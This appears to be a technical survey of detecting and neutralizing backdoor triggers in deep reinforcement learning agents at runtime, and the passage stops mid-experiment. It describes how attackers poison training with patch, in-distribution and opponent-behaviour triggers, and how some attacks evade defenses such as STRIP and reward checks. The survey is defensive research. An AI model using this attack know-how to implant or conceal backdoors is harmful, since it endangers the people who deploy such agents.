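# Detecting and neutralizing backdoor triggers while a reinforcement learning agent is running

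## Backdoored agents and what can be watched while they run

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that earn more reward. Engineers use it in games, robotics, driving and communication networks. A backdoor is a second behavior that an attacker hides in an agent, usually during training. The agent performs normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears, and then acts as the attacker intended.

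Many defenses repair the agent by training it further. Others leave the agent unchanged and work while it is running. Some of these raise an alarm, and some cancel the trigger's effect. All of these runtime defenses depend on what happens between the agent receiving an observation and acting on it.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines it by five elements: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. On each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. In many tasks the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image or a game screen, instead of the full state. Many backdoor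 attacks alter this observation without changing the underlying state.

A policy maps what an agent observes to probabilities over its actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return a policy collects when it starts from that state.

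Many training methods use an "actor" and a "critic", which are either two networks or two outputs of one network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), which the training algorithm uses to judge whether an action did better or worse than average. A finished agent can act without its critic, so a user who downloads a policy may not receive the critic.

### What the attacker builds

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) introduced the first training-time backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained agents on Atari games and stamped a 3×3 patch of pixels on the upper left corner of the screen in some of the training steps. On those steps they set the reward to +1 if the agent took the action they wanted and to −1 if it took any other. In the stronger version of the attack they also overwrote the agent's action. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million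 steps (0.025%) was enough to make the agents play badly when the patch was present, while they still played as well as normally trained agents on clean screens.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) defines the attacker's two aims mathematically. The attacker wants high "attack success", which is the probability that the policy takes the target action when the trigger is in the observation, averaged over all states. For "stealth", the attacker wants a small average gap |V⁺(s) − V(s)| between the value of the backdoor policy and that of an honestly trained policy, measured in the environment without triggers. Ordinary acceptance testing is therefore of little use, because a user who checks the policy's score in a clean environment is measuring the quantity that the attacker has taken care to keep normal.

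### Three kinds of trigger

A pixel patch like the one in the Atari experiments is the simplest trigger. The game never draws a small square in that corner, so a defender who knows what normal screens look like could notice the patch.

An in-distribution trigger combines elements that the environment normally contains in a way that almost never occurs naturally. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines it as a pattern within the set of observations that the environment can produce, and a simple trigger as a pattern outside that set. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid world has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A "river" of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains an extra line of three lava squares. The backdoor activates when the extra line meets the river to form a cross or a T.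 The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the cross, and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 with the cross in view.

Some triggers are hard to classify as in-distribution or not. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a missing tile in the wall of the game Breakout as an in-distribution trigger. Breakout players knock out tiles all the time, but Vyas et al. concede that the game's mechanics would not in practice produce this particular gap. The missing tile would arguably fall outside Ω on Ashcraft and Karra's strict definition, although, like the lava cross, it looks like part of the game.

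The third kind of trigger is another agent's behavior. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) studied two-player contests between simulated robots, where the attacker controls the opponent but cannot edit what the victim observes. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a while. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 49.9% of matches against a normal opponent and 17.0% when the opponent showed the trigger. In a race between four-legged robots, its win rate fell from 49.9% to 23.8%. The attack relied on the memory in the victim's network (an LSTM, which carries information forward from step to step), so the victim kept failing after a brief trigger had ended. The current observation may therefore contain nothing odd when the victim takes a bad action.

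These kinds overlap. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats a patch as a trigger sequence of length one. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts triggers by time, into instant and sequential ones, and a sequential trigger does not require an opponent. In one of its tests, a patch appears in each corner of the screen in clockwise order over four consecutive steps, and the backdoor activates only afterwards.

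### One false observation

A backdoor in an image classifier does its damage at once by causing a wrong label, but an agent's mistake can take much longer to show. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a very small example.

Each state is a point in a plane. In clean play, the agent always starts at a point F and visits only points on the horizontal axis. It has two actions, left and right. Going left from F gives no immediate reward but puts the agent on a path with a long-term return of γ/(1−γ), the same as a reward of 1 on every later step. Going right gives an immediate reward of 1 and takes the agent to a state G, where it can get no further reward. When γ is close to 1, the best policy goes left at F, and so does the backdoor policy.

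Another point, B, lies above the axis. Clean play never reaches B, so the attacker can choose the policy's action there without affecting its normal performance. The attacker makes the policy go right.

When the agent starts at F, the attacker adds an upward shift to the observation, so the policy receives B as its input and outputs "right." The true state is still F, so the environment moves the agent from F to G and gives it a reward of 1. The episode's return is 1, whereas the path on the left would have returned 99 with γ = 0.99.

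A monitor that watched rewards would have recorded a reward of 1 on a step where the reward is normally 0, which looks like an improvement. By the time the low return becomes visible, the agent is stuck in G and the attacker has long since stopped interfering. In this example, an alarm is useful only if it comes between the false observation and the action.

Some attacks take longer to cause a failure. Kiourti and colleagues measured time to failure, the number of consecutive screens on which the trigger has to appear before the agent loses a life. When that number is large, a slower alarm could still help. Reward checks can also catch some attacks during training. Rathbun and colleagues note that earlier attacks inserted rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5 into the Atari game Q*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a simple range check would expose them. Their own attack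 keeps every altered reward within the normal range and still reached a 100% success rate in several environments. Someone who downloads a finished policy can't check the rewards at all, because they never see the ones used to train it.

### The defender's position

Most of this research assumes a defender in that position. Training a good policy takes a lot of data, computing power and tuning, and Chen and colleagues say people increasingly take pretrained policies from vendors or public repositories instead. The defender has such a policy, lacks the resources to retrain it, and does not know whether it contains a backdoor or what the trigger would look like.

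The defender usually has access to an environment without triggers. Bharti and colleagues compare this to a buyer who distrusts a driving policy and test drives the car for a few days in an enclosed facility. The defender records observations, activations and actions there as clean data, then uses them to set a detector's normal range and threshold before deployment. If the real environment differs from the clean one for innocent reasons, the detector may flag the difference as an attack. Chen and colleagues' method needs no clean data, but the defender must have a simulator in which to search for triggers.

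Defenders also differ in how much of the agent they can inspect. With white-box access, they can read the network's weights and the activity of its units. With black-box access, they can only feed in observations and record the output. Some black-box interfaces return the full list of action probabilities, and others return only the action. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) presents a detector designed for the second, stricter case. Even with white-box access, a backdoor can be hard to find. Wang and colleagues point out that a user could spot a suspicious "if triggered" branch in a program's code, but not the same rule spread across a neural network's parameters.

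### From observation to action

The Breakout agent that Bharti and colleagues attacked shows where a defense can intervene. The agent observes the four most recent screens, each reduced to 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. Its policy network has two convolutional layers (the standard kind for images) followed by two ordinary ones, and chooses whether to move left, move right, or stay put. The backdoor makes the agent stay put whenever a 6×6 square appears in the upper left of the arena, so it soon loses its lives.

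The earliest point at which a defender can intervene is the observation, either by comparing it with clean observations or by altering it before the policy receives it. Neither requires access to the network. Sanitization means altering the observation, or later the action, so that the trigger has no effect. Bharti and colleagues sanitize each observation by projecting it onto the directions along which clean observations vary most.

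The network turns each observation into a pattern of activations, the numerical outputs of its units. Vyas and colleagues look for unusual patterns in these activations, reasoning that a trigger that blends into the screen may still produce them. This requires white-box access. If the critic came with the policy, its value estimate can also be monitored, since a trigger may change how much return the critic predicts. Guo and Huang list the lack of a value network as one of the difficulties of the black-box setting.

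The network then outputs its action probabilities, for example 0.6 for left, 0.3 for right and 0.1 for staying put. Yu and colleagues compare these probabilities with their averages and spreads in clean runs. Guo and Huang examine the observation and the chosen action together, taking the preceding steps into account.

A defense has one last chance to intervene after the agent chooses an action and before it carries it out. It can substitute another action, as Yu and colleagues do, or hand control to someone else. For a car, Vyas and colleagues suggest a human operator. A handover is practical only if the alarm is quick and the person is ready to take over.

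### What a verdict covers and how to score it

A detector can judge a whole policy, an episode or a single step. Checking whether a policy contains a backdoor helps a user decide whether to deploy it, but does not identify the moment of an attack. The detector by Vyas and colleagues labels an episode normal or triggered. A step-level detector judges each step using only what has happened so far. In the toy example, only flagging the first step would have saved the agent. Yu and colleagues compute one score for a whole run and use separate step-by-step scores to decide when to replace an action.

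The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of triggered cases that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Both depend on what counts as a case. Vyas and colleagues report that their best detector caught 92% of triggered episodes with 3% false positives, counted per episode. Guo and Huang's detector had a recall of 75.3% and a false positive rate of 10.1%, counted per step, against the attack by Rathbun and colleagues in the game Pong. We can't rank the two detectors from these figures, because an episode contains many steps and each one is another chance for a false alarm.

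Both rates also depend on the threshold, since a more sensitive detector catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered case a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guo and Huang's AUROC for the same test in Pong was 0.843. AUROC is useful for comparing methods on the same data, but a defender must choose one threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee a tolerable false positive rate at that threshold.

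For defenses that intervene, the natural measure is how much of the lost return they win back. Yu and colleagues call this the mitigation rate. It takes the improvement that the defense brings in triggered episodes and divides it by the loss that the trigger caused:

(defended return − undefended return) / (clean return − undefended return)

A result of 0 means the defense recovered none of the lost score, and 1 means it restored the clean score. In the Atari game Seaquest, the backdoor policy averaged 1,662.8 points in clean episodes, 141.2 in triggered episodes, and 1,656.1 in triggered episodes with the defense on. The defense therefore recovered 1,514.9 of the 1,521.6 points lost to the trigger, a result of about 0.996.

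The ratio can exceed 1. The same calculation gives about 1.18 for Breakout, because the defended agent scored 517.8 with the trigger present and the original scored 445.3 without it. Yu and colleagues attribute results above 1 to "regularization effects." The substituted actions may also sometimes be better than the policy's own. The Breakout score also rose, from 445.3 to 465.2, with the defense on and no trigger present. A defense can also lower the score in clean episodes, and return recovery doesn't measure that loss, so evaluations should also report the clean return with the defense on.

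## Early input checks, 2017 to 2023: predicted frames, blended images and recovered states

Runtime checks for reinforcement learning agents are older than the backdoor attacks in TrojDRL. The earliest ones targeted adversarial noise, a tiny change to an input that an attacker calculates to make a trained network make mistakes. This noise exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training, while a backdoor trigger sets off a response that the attacker trained into the network. Both give the agent a false observation, so a check that detects false observations might catch either. Most results from this period come from small tests on older agents and are now mainly of historical interest, but later detectors still use several of the ideas.

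### Comparing the observed frame with a predicted one

An agent's observations follow from one another, so a defender who knows the last few frames and the agent's actions can predict roughly what the next frame should look like. An image classifier receives unrelated pictures, which a defender has to examine one at a time. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a detector based on predicting the next frame in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*.

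The detector contains a second neural network that predicts the current frame from the last few frames and actions. The policy then runs on both the observed frame and the predicted one, and the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of action probabilities (the L1 distance). Suppose the policy gives left, right and staying put probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the predicted frame, but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on the observed one. The distance is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame instead.

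Lin and colleagues tested it on five Atari games, including Pong and Seaquest. They trained each predictor on a million frames of play in which the agent acted randomly 30% of the time. Then they attacked half of all time steps with noise from three standard algorithms. The detector compared favorably in precision and recall with three detectors borrowed from image classification. Agents that switched to the predicted frame kept good scores even when a large share of the steps was under attack. In Pong, less accurate predictors made worse detectors. Lin and colleagues thought the method suited games and indoor robots but would be difficult to extend to the open world, where the next view is much harder to predict.

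An attacked frame becomes one of the predictor's inputs a step later. Lin and colleagues expected this to do little harm because the attacker had calculated the noise to fool the policy, and the predictor is a different network with a different task. Their plots support this for adversarial noise, since the distance still marked attacks that lasted 200 frames. But they considered only attackers who did not know about the defense.

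### Blending the input with clean images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that an attacker who backdoors an image classifier usually wants a trigger that produces the same wrong label whatever else is in the picture. A defender can test for such a trigger by changing the rest of the picture and checking whether the label changes.

When an image arrives, STRIP makes N copies and blends each with a different clean image, chosen at random from a set the defender has kept aside. The classifier then processes all the blended copies. For each copy n, STRIP calculates the entropy of the output, which measures how undecided the classifier is, and then averages over the copies:

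Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

Here yᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. Blending a clean image with another clean image should make the classifier's prediction uncertain, so H is high. If the image contains a trigger, the trigger determines the prediction in every blend, so H is low.

This example uses a network with three possible outputs and, for simplicity, only two blended copies of each image. For a clean image, the outputs might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), with entropies of 1.49 and 1.37 bits and an average of 1.43. For a triggered image, they might be (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.94, 0.03, 0.03), with entropies of 0.16 and 0.39 bits and an average of 0.27. Any threshold between 0.27 and 1.43 separates the two images.

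The defender sets the threshold without seeing a trigger. Gao and colleagues ran the procedure on clean images, fitted a normal distribution to the scores, and chose the value below which a fixed share of clean images would fall. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they set that share at 0.5%, and STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images. It did worse on handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, missing 1.85% of triggered images even with a false positive rate of 1%. These tests used 100 copies per image. Ten were enough on a set of traffic signs, where the check took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

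Gao and colleagues also looked for ways around their own method. A trigger that works only on certain classes of image can escape detection, because blending in an image from another class may stop it from working. An attacker can also train the classifier to give random labels to blended images that contain the trigger. This made the clean and triggered scores similar, but it also raised the clean scores from their usual average of about 1.1 bits to above 3, which a defender who looked at them would notice.

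To use STRIP on an agent, a defender replaces the class probabilities with action probabilities. Entropy can reach 3.3 bits with ten classes but only 1.6 with three actions, which leaves less room for clean and triggered scores to differ. Several actions are also often equally good. While the ball in Breakout is traveling away from the paddle, it matters little whether the paddle moves left, right or not at all. Training therefore does little to favor any one of these actions, so the policy may spread its probability evenly or consistently favor an arbitrary action even when frames are blended.

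Suppose the policy usually keeps the agent still, and the blended copies of a clean screen all give action probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, for an entropy of 0.57. Blending also fades the trigger, so the copies of a triggered screen might give 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.92. The clean screen would look more suspicious than the triggered one because its entropy is lower.

In practice the problem was smaller than this suggests, at least for some backdoors. In 2026 tests on three Atari games, Guo and Huang measured an average AUROC of 0.900 for STRIP against learned patch backdoors, but only 0.482 against backdoors hard-coded as a separate policy.

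Robot controllers often output continuous commands without a list of probabilities. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) adapted STRIP to a controller that plans each action by simulating possible futures. They blended each observation with eight clean ones and measured how closely the resulting actions matched in direction. This separated patched observations from clean ones perfectly, but it worked much less well on a faint trigger spread over the whole image, because blending washed it out. The controller also had to plan nine times at every step, which the researchers judged too slow for real-time control.

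### The classifier defenses that TrojDRL tested

Kiourti and colleagues ran two classifier defenses, Neural Cleanse and activation clustering, on their backdoored Atari agents, but did not test STRIP. For each possible output, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would push every input toward that output. If one output needs a much smaller change than the others, the search has probably found a trigger. Activation clustering checks whether the activations of inputs with the same label fall into separate groups, since a triggered picture of a cat and a real picture of a dog may both get the label "dog" for different reasons.

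These methods look for a trigger that leads to one particular output. Kiourti and colleagues also built untargeted backdoors, which have no such output. Whenever the patch appeared in training, they replaced the agent's action with a random one and set the reward to +1 whatever the action was. The agent learned that any action was good when the patch was present, so it acted almost at random. The untargeted attack took between 80,000 and 320,000 poisoned steps, at least four times as many as the targeted version. They found it just as effective at making the agent fail.

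Neural Cleanse has no target action to find in such a policy, and the triggered screens are spread across all the actions rather than grouped under one. Kiourti and colleagues concluded that the existing classifier defenses did not work for agents. They did not run a third method, spectral signatures, which looks for statistical traces of poisoned training examples, but argued that it would fail too. Their reasoning would also apply to STRIP, because a policy that acts almost at random has high entropy, which STRIP treats as a sign of a clean input.

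The case is weaker for targeted backdoors. Those in TrojDRL chose the target action at least 99% of the time, the kind of regularity that Neural Cleanse and STRIP rely on. Defenders also run Neural Cleanse and activation clustering before deployment, not while the agent is running. Activation clustering needs the poisoned training examples too, which someone who downloads a finished policy doesn't have.

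### Replacing the suspect state

In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) used prediction to defend against backdoors. They described their method, RTS, as the first backdoor defense for a single agent, although Bharti and colleagues had published one the year before.

RTS uses a dynamics model, a network that learns how the environment responds to actions. The model takes the previous state and the action the agent took in it, and predicts the current state:

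ŝₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

If the state that arrives differs from this prediction by more than a threshold, RTS treats it as tampered with and gives the policy the prediction instead. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger and doesn't depend on whether the backdoor has a target action. For image observations, where pixel differences are hard to interpret, Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, comparing the policy's actions on the predicted and received images, much as visual foresight does.

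An ordinary dynamics model learns by minimizing its error in predicting the state. RTS adds a second term for the error in the agent's action:

loss = ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − π(ŝₜ)‖

where π is the policy. The second term matters because a neural network can respond very differently to two almost identical states. A prediction can be close to the truth and still make the agent do the wrong thing.

Chen and colleagues tested RTS in one environment, Hopper, a simulated robot that hops on one leg. They used two backdoored agents, saved after 500,000 and 800,000 steps of the same training process, and trained the dynamics model on 50,000 steps of clean play. In every twenty steps, the attacker showed the trigger either once or twice in a row. The average returns were:

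| Condition | 500,000-step agent | 800,000-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,523 | 2,994 |
| One triggered step, no defense | 1,247 | 998 |
| One triggered step, ordinary model | 1,526 | 2,214 |
| One triggered step, RTS | 1,516 | 3,113 |
| Two triggered steps, no defense | 112 | 64 |
| Two triggered steps, ordinary model | 113 | 679 |
| Two triggered steps, RTS | 1,341 | 3,085 |

The ordinary model worked fairly well with one triggered step, but with two in a row it recovered almost none of the lost return for the first agent and about a fifth for the second. RTS recovered 87% for the first agent and slightly more than all of it for the second.

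Chen and colleagues also found that RTS predicted the state less accurately than the ordinary model. For the 500,000-step agent, its predictions were on average 0.31 away from the real state, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary model. But the actions the agent chose from RTS's predictions were only 0.08 away from the right ones, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model. For a defense that replaces the observation, accurate actions are evidently more important than accurate states.

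The paper's main result is an average loss of 1.41% of the return under attack, across both agents and both attacks. That average includes two results above 100%. In the worst of the four cases, the return fell by 12%. Chen and colleagues report neither a false positive rate nor the return of a defended agent in clean episodes, so it is unknown how much RTS harms performance when there is no attack. They also leave open whether an attacker could design a trigger small enough to stay under the threshold.

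### Drift and contaminated inputs

Two triggered steps in a row are harder than one because of what the model has to work with. On the first triggered step, it predicts from a real state. On the second, the last state it trusts is its own prediction, and the agent's last action was a response to that prediction. Any error now goes back into the model. If each prediction adds an error of up to ε, and each step multiplies the existing error by up to L, then the error after k steps satisfies

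eₖ ≤ L·eₖ₋₁ + ε

With illustrative values of ε = 0.3 and L = 1.2, the bound is 0.66 after two steps, the most Chen and colleagues tested, but about 56 after twenty. Twenty steps is a realistic length for an attack, because in TrojDRL the trigger had to stay on the screen for about twenty consecutive steps before the Breakout agent lost a life.

Drift can also continue after the attack ends. Once the prediction differs from the real state by more than the threshold, RTS will flag the next observation even if the trigger is gone. It will then replace a clean observation with a bad prediction, and it could keep doing so.

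Visual foresight avoids this drift because it predicts from the frames that actually arrived, but those frames may contain the attack. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) retested visual foresight in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. When the attacker calculated new noise for every frame, the agent scored −21 without the defense and 21 with it. When the attacker added one fixed pattern to every frame, the defense raised the score only from −19.8 to 0.4. Against another kind of noise calculated in advance, the defended agent still scored −21. This is probably because the predictor's past frames all contained the same pattern, and some of it carried over into the prediction.

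A trigger patch has more in common with the fixed pattern than with noise that changes every frame. If the predictor's input includes several frames with a gray square in the corner, it may well include the square in the next frame it predicts. The policy would then choose the same bad action for the real and predicted frames, and the measured distance would be close to zero. If so, visual foresight would work best on the first triggered frame, while the past frames were still clean, and detection would weaken as more of the predictor's input frames contained the patch. Neither paper tested this on a backdoored policy.

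RTS has a similar weakness if it misses the first triggered state. That state becomes the input for the next prediction, and the model has learned only from clean play, so its output could be almost anything.

Some agents already have a predictor, because they plan with a learned model of the environment. That model could also serve for the check, but Riaño and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide the backdoor in the model itself. They also point out that a planner that compares its prediction with the next observation finds the mismatch only after it has taken the first bad action.

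All of these methods also need a clean starting point. In Bharti and colleagues' toy example, the attacker shifts the first observation, so a dynamics model would have no earlier state to predict from.

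## Projecting observations onto a clean subspace, 2022

The defense that Bharti and colleagues published in 2022 processes each observation separately, so it needs no earlier state and works from the first step of an episode. Clean observations usually vary in only some of the ways they could. The defender learns those ways from clean data, then removes all other variation from each observation before the policy receives it. The method alters every observation in the same way, without deciding whether a trigger is present.

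In the toy example, deleting the vertical coordinate moves the false observation B back to the true state F, so the policy correctly goes left. A real observation can have thousands of dimensions, and the defender must first find out which directions to delete.

### The algorithm

An observation made of D numbers, such as the brightness of D pixels, is a point in a D-dimensional space. The defender runs the untrusted policy in a clean environment, collects n of these points, s₁ to sₙ, and forms a D×D matrix:

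M̂ = (s₁s₁ᵀ + s₂s₂ᵀ + … + sₙsₙᵀ) / n

The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the i-th and j-th numbers in an observation. If the observations average zero, M̂ is their covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the clean observations along that direction. The defender keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, û₁ to û_d, and builds a projection matrix from them:

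P̂ = û₁û₁ᵀ + û₂û₂ᵀ + … + û_dû_dᵀ

During deployment, the defender multiplies each observation by P̂ and gives the result to the policy. This needs only black-box access. The hats mark estimates of the true matrices M and P, which the defender would get with unlimited clean data. The directions in P span the safe subspace E.

The projection removes only the part of a trigger that is at right angles to the clean subspace, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the clean observations are (2, 1), (−2, −1), (4, 2) and (−4, −2), which all lie on one line. The eigenvalues of M̂ are 12.5 and 0, so the defender keeps one direction, and the projection matrix has rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2). If the true state is (2, 1) and the attacker adds (−1, 2), which is at right angles to the line, the observation becomes (1, 3) and the projection restores (2, 1) exactly. If the attacker adds (1, 0) instead,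 the observation becomes (3, 1) and the projection gives (2.8, 1.4), because part of that trigger lies along the line.

Bharti and colleagues describe their method as a special case of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An earlier defense for image classifiers also used an autoencoder to neutralize backdoor triggers.

Their theory assumes that the clean observations average zero. They note that it extends easily to other cases, but the algorithm as written does not subtract the average, and this can matter. Suppose the clean observations are (1, 1) and (−1, 1) equally often. The second number never changes, yet both eigenvalues of M̂ are 1, so a defender who keeps both directions will let through any change to the second number. If the defender first subtracts the average, (0, 1), the second number has zero variance, and the projection removes the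 change. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the method for mobile networks, subtracts the average before projecting and adds it back afterwards.

### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is that every trigger lies in E⊥, the directions at right angles to the safe subspace E, so a trigger can't change the observation along any direction in E. The trigger can still depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far, and the backdoor can respond to it with any behavior that the other assumptions permit. Vyas and colleagues later built an in-distribution trigger that violated the main assumption and that the projection did not remove.

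The policy must also be Lipschitz, which means that there is a limit L on how quickly its action probabilities change as the observation changes:

‖π(s) − π(s′)‖₁ ≤ L‖s − s′‖₂

The left side is the L1 distance between the two lists of action probabilities, as in visual foresight, and the right side is L times the straight-line distance between the two observations. The proof needs this condition because the projection can move even a clean observation slightly, to a point that never occurs in clean play, where the attacker could have hidden bad behavior. If the policy can change only gradually, a small move does little damage. The condition also restricts the attacker. A trigger that switches the policy from certainly going left to certainly going right produces an L1 distance of 2, so it must have a length of at least 2/L.

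The observation with the trigger added must have an average length of at most B at every step, though the attacker can still use a very large trigger occasionally. Without such a limit, a small error in the estimated subspace could be disastrous. If P̂ lets through 1% of a trigger's length, a trigger of length 10,000 changes the policy's input by 100.

The clean states must also be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution of some width. The constant K is the largest ratio, across all directions, of that width to the actual standard deviation. If K is large, rare states contribute a lot to M, and a small sample may miss them. Finally, the paper assumes that clean states stay within a fixed distance of E, though that distance does not appear in the final result.

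The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the policy is optimal when no trigger is present. Few real policies are optimal, but the same argument bounds any other policy's loss relative to its own value without a trigger.

### The theorem

Let λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_D be the eigenvalues of M. The discarded variance, τ = λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D, is the total variance of clean states along the directions that the projection deletes. The eigengap, g = λ_d − λ_{d+1}, is the difference between the eigenvalues of the last direction kept and the first one deleted.

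Write V* for the optimal value in the clean environment and V̂ for the value of the sanitized policy while the attacker is using the trigger. For any error ε and any failure probability p, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − p that

V* − V̂ ≤ L√τ / (1−γ)² + ε

if the number of clean samples satisfies

n ≥ C · d · B² · L² · K⁴ · (λ₁/g)² · (D + log(2/p)) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

where C is a constant that the paper does not specify. The first term of the bound is the approximation error, which remains however much data the defender collects. The second, ε, is the estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

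Bharti and colleagues give the sample requirement in their abstract as O(D/((1−γ)⁴ε²)). This omits d, B, L, K, the ratio λ₁/g and the term for the failure probability. These omissions are substantial, since d is about 20,000 in one of the paper's two experiments.

The samples must also be independent draws from what the paper calls the discounted state occupancy, which weights the state at step t by (1−γ)γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps of an episode carry half the weight. States late in a long game therefore have little influence on the theorem's subspace or on the discounted return, though they matter more to a user who cares about the final score.

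### How the proof works

The proof starts from the total loss and inserts two intermediate cases. Write V for a value in the clean environment and V_f for a value when the attacker uses the trigger function f. Let π be the backdoor policy, πP the same policy behind the exact projection, and πP̂ the same policy behind the estimated one. Since π is optimal in clean play, the loss is

V(π) − V_f(πP̂) = [V(π) − V(πP)] + [V(πP) − V_f(πP)] + [V_f(πP) − V_f(πP̂)]

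The first bracket is the performance lost by projecting clean observations, the second is the effect of the trigger on a policy with the exact projection, and the third is the performance lost by using an estimate of that projection.

The trigger bracket is zero. Projection is linear, so P(s + f) = Ps + Pf, and Pf = 0 because the trigger f lies in E⊥. The policy therefore receives Ps whether or not the attacker adds the trigger. Its action probabilities are the same at every step, so an adaptive attacker does no better than a simple one.

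The proof bounds the loss in value from projecting clean observations using the standard performance difference lemma. The lemma expresses the difference in value between two policies as an average, over the states that one of them visits, of how differently they act, weighted by how much those differences matter. Acting differently in one state can lower the return by at most 1/(1−γ), the largest possible return when rewards are at most 1. Errors can occur on every step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ). By the Lipschitz condition, the difference in action probabilities is at most L times the distance between s and Ps. The average squared distance is exactly τ, so the average distance is at most √τ. Multiplying these together gives a bound of L√τ/(1−γ)².

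The estimation error follows the same pattern, with a version of the lemma that allows for triggers that depend on the past. The two policies now receive P(s + f) and P̂(s + f). These inputs differ by at most ‖P − P̂‖ times the length of the observation, which averages at most B. The bracket is therefore at most

BL‖P − P̂‖ / (1−γ)²

Here ‖P − P̂‖ is the largest possible distance between the two projections of a vector of length 1. The remaining step is to show that this distance is small when the defender has enough data.

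For that step the proof uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far the eigenvectors of a matrix can turn when the matrix changes slightly. The usual form of the theorem requires a gap between eigenvalues of the true matrix and eigenvalues of the estimated one, so a statistician has to show separately that the estimate has not closed the gap. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs only the gap in the true matrix. From it, Bharti and colleagues obtain

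‖P − P̂‖ ≤ 2√(2d) · ‖M̂ − M‖ / g

An example in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) illustrates why the division by g is unavoidable. A 2×2 matrix with 1.01 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has its leading eigenvector along the first axis. Changing both diagonal entries to 1 and both zeros to 0.01 moves no entry by more than 0.01, but it turns the leading eigenvector by 45 degrees. The eigenvector turns just as far if 0.0001 replaces 0.01 throughout, because the eigengap shrinks along with the change. When the eigengap is small, a defender may therefore estimate M accurately and still delete the wrong directions.

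The last ingredient is a standard bound on the error in M̂ for sub-Gaussian data. With probability at least 1 − p, and for n much larger than D,

‖M̂ − M‖ ≤ CK²λ₁ · √((D + log(2/p)) / n)

Combining the last three inequalities and solving for n gives the theorem's sample requirement. Most of the factors appear squared because the error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

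The proof uses looser bounds than necessary, which doesn't make the theorem wrong but does increase the amount of data it requires. The bound by Yu and colleagues contains √d because it covers all d angles between the two subspaces together, while this proof needs only the largest angle. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives a version for the largest angle without the √d, and using it would remove the factor d from the sample requirement. The √2 is also unnecessary, since *Spectral Methods for Data Science* shows that ‖P − P̂‖ equals the sine of the largest angle.

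### A trigger in an unused byte

The first experiment is a nearly ideal case for the method. The agent plays the Atari game Boxing using values from the simulator's memory instead of the screen. Each observation has 32 bytes, eight from each of the last four time steps. The training scheme comes from Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, who gave their agent seven values per step: the clock, the two scores, and the horizontal and vertical positions of the two boxers. During training, they reversed the sign of the reward whenever the trigger was present. Their agent averaged 52.22 points over 100 clean games and −62.69 over 100 triggered ones.

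Bharti and colleagues put their trigger in the 28th of the 32 bytes, which is always zero in clean play. When the attacker sets it to 255, the agent walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back.

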